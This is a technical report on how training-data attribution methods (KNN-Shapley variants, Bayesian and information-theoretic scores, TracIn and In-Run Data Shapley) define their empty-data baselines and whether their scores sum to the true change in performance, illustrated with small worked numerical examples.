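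*A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, by Wang and Jia, corrects the original utility function by dividing by min(K, |S|) instead of K and setting U(empty) to 1/C, the accuracy of random guessing among C classes. The attributions then sum to U(D) − 1/C, the improvement over guessing. For example, if the training set is a single correctly labelled example, it scores 1 − 1/C.

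### Which of the two changes matters

Suppose K = 2, the classes are cat and dog, and the test image is a cat. The training images, from nearest to farthest, are a cat, a dog and another cat. We can make the two changes separately:

| Utility | Near cat | Dog | Far cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 version | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Only the empty set changed, to ½ | 0.167 | −0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |
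| Only the division changed | 0.417 | −0.333 | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| Both changed (2023 version) | 0.250 | −0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |

The new empty-set value lowers every score by 1/(Cn), here 1/6. The new division does not change the total, but it widens the gap between the cats' scores and the dog's from 0.5 to 0.75.

Subtracting one version's recursion from the other's gives the general rule. When n is at least K, the new division adds this amount to the score of example i:

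(½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K)/(n − 1) × (mᵢ − p)

Here p is the share of training examples with the correct label. These amounts sum to zero over the training set, and for K = 1 they are all zero. Two training examples with the same label receive the same amount for every test example, so the correction can't change their order. It can reorder examples from different classes only if one of those classes is more common in the test set.

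Wang and Jia's note tests how well the two versions find mislabelled data. On 13 datasets, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, set K = 5 and flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of examples. The corrected version had a higher F1 score on seven datasets and tied on six, with a largest gain of 0.015. They also tried a rule that splits the scores into two clusters and flags everything below the lower cluster's centre. Under this rule, the corrected version scored higher on eight datasets and tied on five, with a largest gain of 0.034. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change which examples either rule flags, so these small gains come from the new division rather than the new empty-set value. The two versions tie under both rules on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally or almost equally common.

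For regression, both versions use minus the squared error and give an empty dataset a prediction of 0. Take the two-observation example with K = 2 and the usual factor of ½ in the loss. In the 2019 version, the label 2 alone predicts 2/2 = 1 and the label 4 alone predicts 4/2 = 2, so the labels score 1.5 and 3. In the corrected version, each label alone predicts itself, and both score 2.25. The total is 4.5 either way, because the versions differ only in what a single label predicts. An empty model of w = 0 gives the same total and has the same weakness, because a prediction of 0 is no more neutral than any other number. If every label, including the test label, were 100 higher, the total would be ½ × 103² = 5,304.5.

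### An accurate approximation can lose the whole total

Jia and colleagues also offer a faster approximation that uses only the nearest examples. It sets the scores of distant examples to 0 and runs the recursion inwards from there. Each score is then within a chosen error ε of its exact value, but the sum of the scores can be far from the exact total.

Suppose all 1,000 training examples have the correct label. Each has an exact score of 0.001, so the total is 1. The approximation starts from 0, and every difference in the recursion is also 0, so all 1,000 scores and their total are 0. Nobody would be paid in a data market that used these scores, even though each score is off by only 0.001 and the nearest examples keep their order.

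### When no neighbour is close enough

In *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023), Wang, Zhu and colleagues let every training example within a fixed distance of the test input vote, however many there are. They do this mainly for privacy. One person's score can reveal whether someone else's data is in the training set, and this version is easier to protect with random noise. If no example is within range, the utility is a constant, which their derivation sets to 1/C.

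A dataset of a million examples can therefore have the same utility as an empty one if all of them are out of range. In that case, every score is zero. Otherwise, only the examples within range share U(D) − 1/C. With ten classes and four examples in range, all correctly labelled, each scores 0.9/4 = 0.225.

The constant applies to every subset with no example in range, including the empty set, so changing it doesn't shift all scores equally. Raising it by d lowers the score of each of the c examples in range by d/c and leaves the others at 0, which can change the ranking. If the only example in range has the wrong label, it scores −1/C with a constant of 1/C, below all the examples out of range. With a constant of 0, it would tie with them.

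*Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) uses a third convention. Closer neighbours have larger votes, and U is 1 if the winning class is correct and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as correct. With no neighbours, every class has zero votes, so all classes tie and the formula gives U(empty) = 1. Adding a correctly labelled example to the empty set leaves U unchanged, while adding a wrongly labelled one with a positive weight lowers it by 1. For a single test example, the attributions can only sum to 0 or −1.

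The table compares the conventions for a test example with two possible classes, when every neighbour that votes has the correct label:

| Method | U(empty) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley, 2019 | 0 | 1 |
| KNN-Shapley, 2023 | 1/C | 0.5 |
| Threshold KNN-Shapley | 1/C | 0.5 |
| Weighted KNN-Shapley | 1 | 0 |

Of these values, 1/C is the easiest to defend, because a classifier with no data could guess and be right that often. A total of 0 for a perfect prediction is hard to interpret as the data's contribution.

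### Fine-tuning: the total is the gain over the pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually for a specific task. If that dataset is empty, training makes no updates and the result is the pretrained model. U(empty) is the pretrained model's measured performance, and the Shapley values of the fine-tuning examples sum to the gain from fine-tuning. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the total is 30 percentage points. The pretraining data receive no credit because they are present in every subset.

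The fine-tuning data may deserve more credit than those 30 points. Suppose an untrained model has an accuracy of 10%, and a model trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data reaches 50%. If the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data are the two players, pretraining adds 50 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, for a Shapley value of 45. Fine-tuning adds 40 or 30, for a value of 35. The total is now 80 points, and the fine-tuning data get 5 more than before because they could have replaced some of what the model learned in pretraining. The 30-point total suits a buyer who already has the pretrained model.

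A pretrained model also needs an output layer that suits the task. Ghorbani and Zou's skin-lesion classifier needed a new last layer. With a random one, the model's predictions before any fine-tuning would be no better than guesses, even though the layers below it are pretrained. A language model that answers in words already in its vocabulary doesn't have this problem.

KNN-Shapley on embeddings credits the benefit of pretraining to the labelled examples, whereas fine-tuning from a working pretrained model subtracts it. To value images, KNN-Shapley first needs a public model to turn them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar images close together. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that the scores then measure the value of the embeddings rather than the original images. They consider this reasonable because fine-tuning only the last layer of a public model is common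 practice. Without labelled examples, even excellent embeddings only allow a guess, so U(empty) is still 1/C. If ten labelled images are enough for 95% accuracy on ten classes, they share 85 percentage points, although most of the learning happened in pretraining.

### Bayesian models: the total is the change from the prior

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters that represents what we believe before seeing the data. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior. With no data, the posterior is the prior, so the model still makes a prediction when the dataset is empty.

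In the two-observation example, let the prior for w have mean m and the same variance as the noise in the labels. The prior then counts as much as one observation with label m, and after n labels the prediction is

(m + sum of the labels)/(n + 1)

For m = 0, the predictions are 0 with no data, 1 with the label 2, 2 with the label 4, and 2 with both. The label 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The label 4 adds 2 or 1 and gets 1.5. Their sum is 2, the change from the prior prediction to the final one. Other prior means give other totals:

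| Prior mean | No data | Label 2 alone | Label 4 alone | Both | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 5.33 | −2.83 | −1.83 | −4.67 |

An ordinary model with w = 0 as its empty state had a total of 3, because training moved w all the way to 3 and the starting value did not affect the final prediction. A prior still affects the prediction after training, which is why the prediction here is 2. Raising the prior mean by 1 raises the baseline by 1 and the final prediction by ⅓, so the total falls by only ⅔.

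We can get the same predictions without a Bayesian interpretation by adding a penalty of ½w² to the training loss. On an empty dataset only the penalty is left, and its single minimum at w = 0 makes the empty model well defined. Like a prior, the penalty affects every prediction.

A prior mean therefore has the advantage that we can test it, unlike a value for U(empty) chosen by convention. If a prior mean of 10 is a bad choice, the predictions suffer, whereas a bad convention for U(empty) changes only the scores, so no test of the model will reveal it.

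### Measuring information instead of predictions

A prior also says how uncertain the model is, and data usually reduce that uncertainty. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use the reduction as the measure of a training example's importance. They measure uncertainty about the model's output at a test input by its entropy, in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The paper defines two scores for a subset S:

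- Information loss is the rise in entropy when we remove S from the full training set.
- Information gain is the fall in entropy when we train on S alone, starting from the prior.

For normal distributions, each is half the logarithm of a ratio of variances. In the two-observation example, with a prior variance and a noise variance of 1, the variance of w is 1 with no data, ½ with one label and ⅓ with both. Together the two labels provide ½ ln 3 = 0.549 nats by either measure, but the individual scores don't add up to that:

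| | Label 2 | Label 4 | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0.549 |
| Information loss | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.405 | 0.549 |

The labels carry partly overlapping information, so the sum of the gains includes the overlap twice. The sum of the losses omits it, because each label can partly replace the other. A Shapley value would average the two cases and give each label 0.275, for a total of 0.549.

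Tailor and colleagues criticize additive scores for overcounting near-duplicates, and they look for the best set of examples instead of assigning each example a share. Their algorithm builds this set one example at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty. The gains from each step sum to the total reduction in uncertainty. In our example, the first label adds 0.347 and the second 0.203, for a total of 0.549. But whichever label is added first gets the larger number, even though the two are equally informative.

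The individual scores do nearly add up when the noise is very large, because each label then provides so little information that the overlap hardly matters. The paper proves that information gain and information loss approach the same formula in this limit, a sum over the examples in the subset. If we raise the noise variance to 100, the total is 0.00990, the two gains sum to 0.00995 and the two losses to 0.00985.

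These scores don't depend on the labels' values. Replacing the label 4 with 400 would move the prediction far but leave every number in the table unchanged, because the variance in this model doesn't depend on the labels. The prior mean has no effect for the same reason, but the prior variance does. Raising it from 1 to 100 increases the total from 0.549 to 2.65 nats. A completely flat prior makes the total infinite, so the empty dataset again gives no usable baseline. The information loss from removing one label stays finite and approaches 0.347 nats as the prior flattens.

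### What the information scores find in practice

Ordinary neural networks don't come with a prior over their outputs, so Tailor and colleagues replace the trained network with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that treats two inputs as related if the network's outputs for them respond similarly to small changes in its parameters. They calculate these responses at the trained parameters, so the "prior" depends on the whole training set, and information gain doesn't start from a state without data. They also tune the noise variance on held-out data, which affects the total information gain in nats.

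Their main test removes the highest-scoring training examples of the same class as a test input, retrains the network and checks whether it now gets that input wrong. They used 100 correctly classified test images each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and 50 sentence pairs from RTE, a language task. The information methods caused the most errors on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though Park and colleagues' TRAK was very close on CIFAR-10. On RTE, an influence function method caused more errors when few examples were removed.

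Another test had a known answer because the researchers added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels, so that the network misclassified any image with the pattern. There were 50 altered images per class, and each method had to find the right 50 for a given test image. Information loss found practically all of them, information gain found 97.4%, the influence function method found 5.8%, and TRAK found 0.9%. However, comparing the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5%, so this task doesn't require a measure of information.

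The starting point mattered more when the task was to choose a small training set. A new network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random choice, 23.2% for the influence function method and 15.7% for TRAK. Much of the older methods' disadvantage came from choosing too many images of some classes, but they still did worse than information gain after the researchers balanced the classes. Information loss did much worse than information gain, which makes sense because it measures what a full dataset would lose, whereas building a small dataset requires knowing what each image adds to a nearly empty one.

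### A prior can stand for earlier data

A prior often comes from previously analysed data. Suppose we start with a flat prior and observe a single label of 0. The posterior has mean 0 and variance equal to the noise variance. This is the first prior in the table of predictions, and its predictions of 0, 1, 2 and 2 are the averages of the label sets {0}, {0, 2}, {0, 4} and {0, 2, 4}.

The total of 2 is therefore also what the labels 2 and 4 contribute to a model that has already learned from a label of 0. Like pretraining data, the old label affects every prediction but receives no score. To score it, we would have to count it as a third training example and start from the flat prior, which makes no prediction.

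## TracIn: test loss before training minus test loss after

Data Shapley needs a value for a model trained on no data, and someone has to choose that model. Every actual training run already has one, given by the parameters just before the first update. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses those parameters as the baseline. Its method, TracIn, follows a single run and records how the loss on one test example changes as the model trains on each training example.

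### Each update belongs to one example

Suppose that training uses one example per update. Let w₀ be the initial parameters, w_t the parameters after t updates, and ℓ(w, z′) the loss on the test example z′. The idealised TracIn score of a training example z is

score of z = Σ [ℓ(w_t, z′) − ℓ(w_{t+1}, z′)], summed over the updates that used z

A positive score means that the example lowered the test loss, so the score has the opposite sign to the change in loss (after minus before). An example that is never used in an update scores zero.

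Lemma 3.1 of the paper gives the total. If training ends after T updates, the scores of all training examples sum to

ℓ(w₀, z′) − ℓ(w_T, z′)

Each update belongs to exactly one example, so the scores sum to the total loss change over all updates. The intermediate losses cancel, as the intermediate utilities do along one order in Data Shapley. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls it vacuous to say that the training set as a whole causes the entire change in test loss between the random initial parameters and the final ones. The total is true by construction, so only the way TracIn divides it among the examples is open to dispute.

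Pruthi and colleagues based TracIn on the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the change in a function between two points equals the integral of its gradient along a path between them. Integrated Gradients applies the theorem to a straight line between two inputs. TracIn applies it to a path through parameter values, from the initial model to the trained one. This path is made of discrete steps, and the training run determines which steps they are.

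### The two labels in two orders

In the two-observation example, suppose training starts at w = 0 and makes one update per label with a step size of 0.5. The gradient of the loss on a label is w − label, so each update moves w halfway to the label it uses.

If the label 2 comes first, w moves from 0 to 1 and the test loss falls from 4.5 to 2, so the label 2 scores 2.5. The label 4 then moves w from 1 to 2.5 and the test loss falls to 0.125, so the label 4 scores 1.875. The total is 4.375.

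If the label 4 comes first, it moves w from 0 to 2 and scores 4.0. The label 2 now finds w at exactly 2, changes nothing and scores 0. The table adds two other starting values:

| Start | Order | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 2, 4 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 4.375 |
| w = 0 | 4, 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| w = 3 | 2, 4 | −0.125 | 0.094 | −0.031 |
| w = 3 | 4, 2 | 0.094 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
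| w = 10 | 2, 4 | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| w = 10 | 4, 2 | 6.875 | 16.5 | 23.375 |

After one pass, the order affects both the total and the shares. After many passes, it has almost no effect on the total but still affects the shares. If we repeat either order from w = 0 until w alternates between 2.67 and 3.33, the total approaches 4.44. In the order 2, 4 each label ends up with 2.22, and in the order 4, 2 the label 2 ends up with −0.18 and the label 4 with 4.62. Two runs can therefore start from the same model and reach practically the same test loss, even though the label 2 lowered the loss overall in one run and raised it in the other.

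A single pass of idealised TracIn does the same calculation as Ghorbani and Zou's Gradient Shapley does for one random order of the training examples, with minus the test loss as the measure of performance. Gradient Shapley then averages over many orders. Averaging over the two possible orders from w = 0 gives scores of 1.25 and 2.94, which no longer depend on which label came first.

### A random model as the baseline

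TracIn's baseline, the untrained model, always has an output. If its parameters are initialised randomly, the total attribution depends on the seed, so averaging over several seeds helps. In *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, Sundararajan and Krichene (2022) used TracIn to study whether people who contribute data to a model benefit from it as much as they benefit others. For a film recommender, they averaged the scores over ten random initialisations.

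For two health models, they deliberately chose initial parameters that made the model predict the average training label for everyone, which they called a "reasonable baseline". In the two-observation example that average is 3, so training starts at the best possible prediction and the total is practically zero. This baseline is far more sensible than a random network, but it comes from the training labels, and no example receives credit for it. The total measures only how much training lowers the test loss compared with predicting the average label.

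### From loss changes to gradients

The idealised score requires the test loss after every update, so the test examples have to be known before training starts. Pruthi and colleagues replace each loss change with an estimate from gradients. For a small step, the change in test loss is roughly the test gradient times the change in the parameters, and plain gradient descent changes the parameters by −η times the training gradient, where η is the step size. This gives

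score of z ≈ Σ η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up. An example scores highly if its own gradient points the same way as the test example's.

When training starts at w = 0 and uses label 2 before label 4, label 2 scores 0.5 × (0 − 3) × (0 − 2) = 3.0. This step moves w to 1, where label 4 scores 0.5 × (1 − 3) × (1 − 4) = 3.0. The scores sum to 6.0, but the test loss fell by only 4.375. The sum also exceeds the initial test loss of 4.5, which is the most the loss could have fallen.

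The estimate treats the test loss as a straight line within each update, but the loss flattens out as w approaches 3. With a squared loss, each update's error is half the square of the change in w. The two errors here are 0.5 and 1.125, which add up to the excess of 1.625. The errors all have the same sign, so they add up over a run instead of cancelling. The same happens for any test loss that curves upwards along the path.

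They also keep accumulating after the model has stopped improving. Once w alternates between 2.67 and 3.33, the test loss stays the same because both values are equally far from the test label. The idealised scores stop growing, but the gradient version adds 0.22 to each label's score on every pass, so the sum grows by 44 over 100 more passes. With a smaller step size of η = 0.05, each extra pass adds only 0.003 to the sum.

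### Several examples in one update

In practice, each training update averages the gradients of a minibatch of examples, so all the examples in it share one loss change. Pruthi and colleagues say they cannot extend the idealised definition to this case because there is "no obvious way to redistribute the loss change" among the examples.

Hammoudeh and Lowd consider splitting the total equally among examples, which preserves it exactly. They reject this because helpful and harmful examples would get the same score. Constraining the sum is therefore not enough to make a good attribution method.

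The gradient version avoids this difficulty because the minibatch gradient is an average over its b members. The estimated loss change is therefore a sum with one term per member, and each example gets its own term, divided by b. This sum only estimates the loss change. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) divides the exact change by averaging the test gradient along each step. A Shapley value can also divide the exact change, and In-Run Data Shapley uses one to divide an approximation that includes curvature.

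Even when the sum is right, the individual scores can grow without limit. Suppose the test label is 5 instead of 3 and every update uses both training labels. Training converges to w = 3, where the gradients from the two training labels cancel. The test gradient there is −2, so every further update adds +0.5 to the score of label 4 and −0.5 to the score of label 2. After 100 such updates, the scores have changed by +50 and −50, but the model and the total score have not changed.

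Sundararajan and Krichene observed this on a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. When they extended its training from 200 to 1,000 steps, its test loss rose by only about 1%, but the credits grew and the balance between what people gave and received largely disappeared. They suspect that the cause is again large individual gradients that nearly cancel when summed. Completeness does not prevent this, because credits of +50 and −50 have the same sum as credits of +0.5 and −0.5.

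### Checkpoints

Retracing every update of a long run is too expensive, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses checkpoints, which most training runs save anyway. It calculates the gradients of all training examples at each checkpoint and adds up the products:

score of z = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′), summed over the checkpoints i

Pruthi and colleagues assume that, between consecutive checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and keeps the step size constant. They need the first assumption only for an approximate form of Lemma 3.1, and they consider TracInCP a useful measure of influence without that assumption.

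The formula replaces the parameters at each visit with those at the next checkpoint. With the order 2, 4 and one checkpoint after the pass, at w = 2.5, the label 2 scores −0.125 and the label 4 scores 0.375. The next table compares this with the other versions, all from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5:

| Version | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 | Sum | Real fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
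| Idealised | 2.5 | 1.875 | 4.375 | 4.375 |
| Gradients at each update | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.375 |
| Gradients, both labels in one minibatch | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.375 |
| Gradients at one checkpoint after the pass | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 4.375 |

The checkpoint version misses almost the entire loss reduction and reverses the sign of the attribution to the label 2. By the checkpoint, w has passed 2, so training on that label would move w away from 3. The step size here is very large, and a checkpoint in a real run would be closer to the parameters it stands in for.

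Real applications depart from the total in other ways. For an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, Pruthi and colleagues trained a network for 270 passes through the data and used every 30th checkpoint, starting with the 30th. The sum over these nine checkpoints therefore covers at most nine of the 270 passes. They took gradients only from the last layer, which leaves out the other layers' contributions to the loss change. The checkpoint formula also doesn't divide by the batch size b, which was 1,000, so the sum is 1,000 times too large for training that averages over minibatches.

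The calculation also leaves out the initial model. Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning of training, where the loss fluctuates, although the loss often falls furthest there. The result is a weighted sum of gradient products with no clear relation to the test loss before training minus the test loss after.

TracInCP has one advantage over the exact version. It scores all examples at the same checkpoints, so the order in which training used them between checkpoints no longer matters. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that two identical training examples always get the same TracInCP score, although their scores under the exact version can differ by several orders of magnitude.

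### Weight decay leaves a remainder

Many training procedures shrink the parameters slightly at every update, a technique called weight decay. With decay strength λ, an update on the example z_t is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t [∇ℓ(w_t, z_t) + λw_t]

Putting this into the gradient estimate gives two terms for the fall in test loss:

η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z_t) + η_t λ ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · w_t

The left-hand term is the TracIn score for this update. The other is the decay term, which contains no training example and would be there even if the data had no effect on the parameters. Over the whole run, the scores therefore add up to roughly the starting test loss minus the final test loss, minus the sum of the decay terms.

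Suppose that every update uses both labels and λ = 0.5. Training settles at w = 2, where the labels' average pull towards 3 balances the decay towards 0. This is the same prediction as the Bayesian model with a prior mean of 0. At w = 2, the label 2 has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero. The label 4 scores 0.5 per update, and the decay term is −0.5. Without the decay term, the total score would rise by 50 over 100 further updates while the test loss stayed at ½.

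The remainder can have its own entry, like the separate bias score that accounts for a constant in feature attribution. Sundararajan and Krichene instead divide it among the examples. Their recommender represents each user and each film by a list of numbers and penalises large numbers. They split each user's penalty equally among that user's ratings, and each film's penalty equally among that film's ratings. This leaves no remainder, but each score then includes a share of a penalty that the example had no part in. A separate entry seems better because it shows how much of the loss change can't be attributed to the data.

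*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed test example and checkpoint, the decay term is the same for every candidate training example. Adding it to each score changes the scores but not their ranking at that checkpoint. But adding the full term to the scores of all n examples would count it n times in the total.

### Momentum and Adam

With momentum, each update also repeats a fraction of the previous update. Suppose that fraction is ½ in the run with the order 2, 4. The label 2 moves w from 0 to 1 as before. The next update moves w from 1 to 3, with 1.5 of the movement coming from the label 4 and 0.5 carried over from the label 2. Idealised TracIn attributes this update's entire 2.0 reduction in test loss to the label 4, so the total is right but part of the credit goes to the wrong label. Dividing the 2.0 in proportion to the movement would give 1.5 to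 the label 4 and 0.5 to the label 2.

The gradient version has the opposite problem because it ignores the leftover movement. With the common fraction of 0.9, a gradient's effects on later updates eventually add up to nine times its immediate effect, so a sum that omits them can be far too small.

Adam, the optimiser used to train most large models, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, based on the size of that parameter's recent gradients. AdamW adds weight decay. Pruthi and colleagues expected that they could adapt the derivation to other optimisers without changing the checkpoint formula, but Hammoudeh and Lowd say the estimator would have to change significantly.

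*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) derives the total for AdamW. It writes the trained model's output as the sum of the initial model's output, one term for each training example and one term for weight decay. An earlier example gets credit for the part of its gradient that momentum carries into later updates. The loss can be split in the same way, so TracIn's baseline still applies with AdamW, with weight decay as a separate term.

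That entry can be large. Eichin and colleagues trained a small Transformer on addition modulo 113, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they learn the general rule. Towards the end of training, weight decay influenced the predictions more than the training examples did.

Their division is exact, but it takes Adam's step sizes as given, and removing a training example would change them. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* as one reason methods derived for plain gradient descent mispredict the effect of leaving an example out of an AdamW run.

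### How close the sums come to the real loss change

Pruthi and colleagues compared the gradient estimate with the real change in loss at every update of a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Over 100 random test images, the correlation between the two was 0.978. The estimate is therefore large when the real change is large, but, as with Ghorbani and Zou's checks, a correlation can't show that the sum is right. Estimates twice the size of the real changes would correlate perfectly with them, but their sum would be twice as large as it should be. A small error in the same direction at each update would hardly affect the correlation, but over thousands of updates it could change the total substantially.

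The TracIn paper tested whether ranking training images by influence could identify mislabelled ones in CIFAR-10. For the test, 10% of the training images were given the wrong class that a model trained on correct labels rated most likely. The images were then sorted by their influence on their own loss, highest first. This influence tends to be high for mislabelled images because other images usually don't help the model learn the wrong label. The first 20% of the list contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for two older methods, influence functions and representer points.

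This is good evidence that TracIn finds mislabelled data, but it can't show that the scores add up to the right total. Each image's score is its influence on itself, so each score belongs to a different total, and there is no reason to add them up. Pruthi and colleagues also report similar results when they weighted all checkpoints equally, even though the step size fell by a factor of 1,000 between the first checkpoint and the last. Because that change in weighting barely affected the results, the test provides little evidence about the sum.

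Sundararajan and Krichene measured the gap for a recommender trained on MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. Training took 1,000 updates, each using all the training data. For each update, they added up the gradient scores over all training and test ratings and compared the sum with the real change in test loss. In 80% of the updates, the difference was at most 1.1% of the real change. They add that a smaller step size would reduce it.

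So the sums can be accurate when the steps are small and none is skipped. The step size here was 0.0002, and the scores included weight decay. However, the figure is for the whole test set at once, where errors on individual predictions can cancel. We also can't tell from it how large the error was in the remaining 200 updates or over the full run.

Eichin and colleagues obtained a much smaller error by averaging the test gradient along each step instead of taking it only at the start. They tested this on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, by running one update from each of 37 saved checkpoints. The average loss change was about −0.0006, and the attributions summed to the loss change with an average error of less than 0.01%. This confirms that the method can divide up the loss change from a single update, but 37 updates are far too few to account for the loss change over all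 of pretraining.

Pruthi and colleagues advise TracIn users to look at enough influential examples to "account for the loss on the test example", which requires an accurate total. With the idealised scores, we could stop once the examples covered, say, 90% of the loss reduction. We can't tell when we've reached 90% if the scores come from nine checkpoints and one layer and are missing a factor of 1,000.

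### One run, or what would happen without the data

A more basic objection is that TracIn describes what happened in one run, while people who want to remove or buy data need to know what would happen in another. In the run with the order 2, 4, the label 2 scores 2.5. If we train only on the label 4, w ends at 2 instead of 2.5 and the test loss is 0.5 instead of 0.125. Removing the label 2 raises the loss by only 0.375, because the update on the label 4 then makes up most of the lost reduction. The label 4 comes last, so no later update compensates for its absence, and removing it raises the loss by exactly its score of 1.875.

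Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, compared TracIn with retraining on a larger scale. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on a mixture of four small datasets. Two taught the same task as the test questions, such as naming the number that follows another, and two taught an unrelated task. Within each pair, one dataset used the test's answer format and the other used a different one. They then retrained the model without each dataset in turn.

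In both versions of the experiment, removing the dataset with the same task and the same format harmed the model most. TracIn correctly scored both relevant datasets above the unrelated ones, but it ranked the most important dataset second and gave it a score close to the average of the four. The published scores are standardised, so they can't be used to check what the original scores sum to.

Pruthi and colleagues reply that retraining is the wrong test when a dataset contains copies. Deleting one of two identical examples usually changes nothing, so each copy scores about zero under leave-one-out, even if the two together account for everything the model learned. TracIn instead measures how much the test loss changed when the model trained on each copy. Sundararajan and Krichene's results add a practical argument for TracIn, because the effect of removing one person's ratings was mostly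 noise. They divided each person's average contribution to others by its standard deviation over ten random splits of the data. For 90% of people, this ratio was below 0.49 with removal and above 76 with TracIn.

The reply is right that leave-one-out handles copies badly, but idealised TracIn does too. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) note in *Simfluence* that it tends to credit whichever copy came first. In their example, two training examples each halve the loss. If the loss starts at 100, the first lowers it to 50 and the second to 25, so they score 50 and 25. Reversing their order swaps the scores. Their method predicts the loss over a whole run and allows an example to reduce the loss by a percentage as well as by a fixed amount. When they fine-tuned language models, its predictions had a mean squared error 75% lower than those of existing attribution methods, which add up fixed amounts.

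Two copies of the label 3 show the same effect. From w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, TracIn gives the first copy 3.375 and the second 0.844. Leave-one-out gives both copies 0 if training runs to the end, since either one alone is enough to reach w = 3. The Shapley value, with w = 0 as the empty model, gives each copy 2.25. The argument about duplicates is therefore a good reason to want scores that add up to the data's combined effect, but it favours the Shapley value over a single run of TracIn.

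TracInCP gives the copies equal scores, but the scores don't add up to the loss reduction. With a checkpoint after the pass, each copy scores 0.281, for a total of 0.563, while the loss falls by 4.219. Averaging the idealised scores over many runs in random order would give each copy 2.11 and preserve the full total of 4.219. But that requires many training runs and the loss after every update, which TracIn was meant to avoid.

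Scores that add up to the loss change in one training run also don't necessarily predict the results of other runs. Eichin and colleagues tested how well their scores, which add up almost perfectly, predicted the behavior of models retrained on different subsets of CIFAR and MNIST images. None of the methods they compared did well. Their scores did only about as well as TracIn, and TRAK, which doesn't divide up a loss change, did slightly better.

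## In-Run Data Shapley: dividing each update's loss change

Exact TracIn scores require one training example per update, because TracIn has no rule for dividing a loss change among the examples in a minibatch. In-Run Data Shapley, from *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, uses the Shapley value to divide this change. It treats each update as a separate cooperative game in which the players are the examples in the batch and the payoff is the fall in loss on a validation example. The validation example has the same role as the test example in TracIn.

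### A game for every update

Let w_t be the parameters before update t, B_t the batch, η_t the step size and z′ the validation example. The utility of a subset S of the batch is the fall in loss when the update uses only the examples in S:

U_t(S) = ℓ(w_t, z′) − ℓ(w_t − η_t Σ ∇ℓ(w_t, z), z′), summed over the examples z in S

If S is empty, there are no gradients to add, so the parameters stay at w_t and U_t(empty) = 0. This zero follows from the definition, whereas retraining-based Data Shapley requires choosing a model for the empty training set.

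An example's score for the update is its Shapley value in this game. Examples outside the batch can't affect the update, so they score zero. The scores for update t therefore sum to

U_t(B_t) − U_t(empty) = ℓ(w_t, z′) − ℓ(w_{t+1}, z′)

An example's score for the whole run is the sum of its scores over all T updates. When we add up all the examples' scores, the intermediate losses cancel and leave ℓ(w₀, z′) − ℓ(w_T, z′). This is also TracIn's total, so the untrained model is still the baseline for the run as a whole.

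The paper's formulas define utility as the loss after the update minus the loss before, which would give helpful examples negative scores. In its experiments, however, negative scores indicate harmful examples, so this report reverses the sign in the formulas to match.

### One update on both labels

In the two-observation example, one update from w = 0 sums the two gradients, −2 and −4, and uses a step size of 0.5. It moves w to 3 and lowers the test loss from 4.5 to 0. An update using only the label 2 would move w to 1 and lower the loss by 2.5. An update using only the label 4 would move w to 2 and lower the loss by 4.0.

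The label 2 adds 2.5 if it comes first and 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 1.5. The label 4 adds 4.0 if it comes first and 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0 if it comes second, so its score is 3.0. The two scores sum to the full 4.5.

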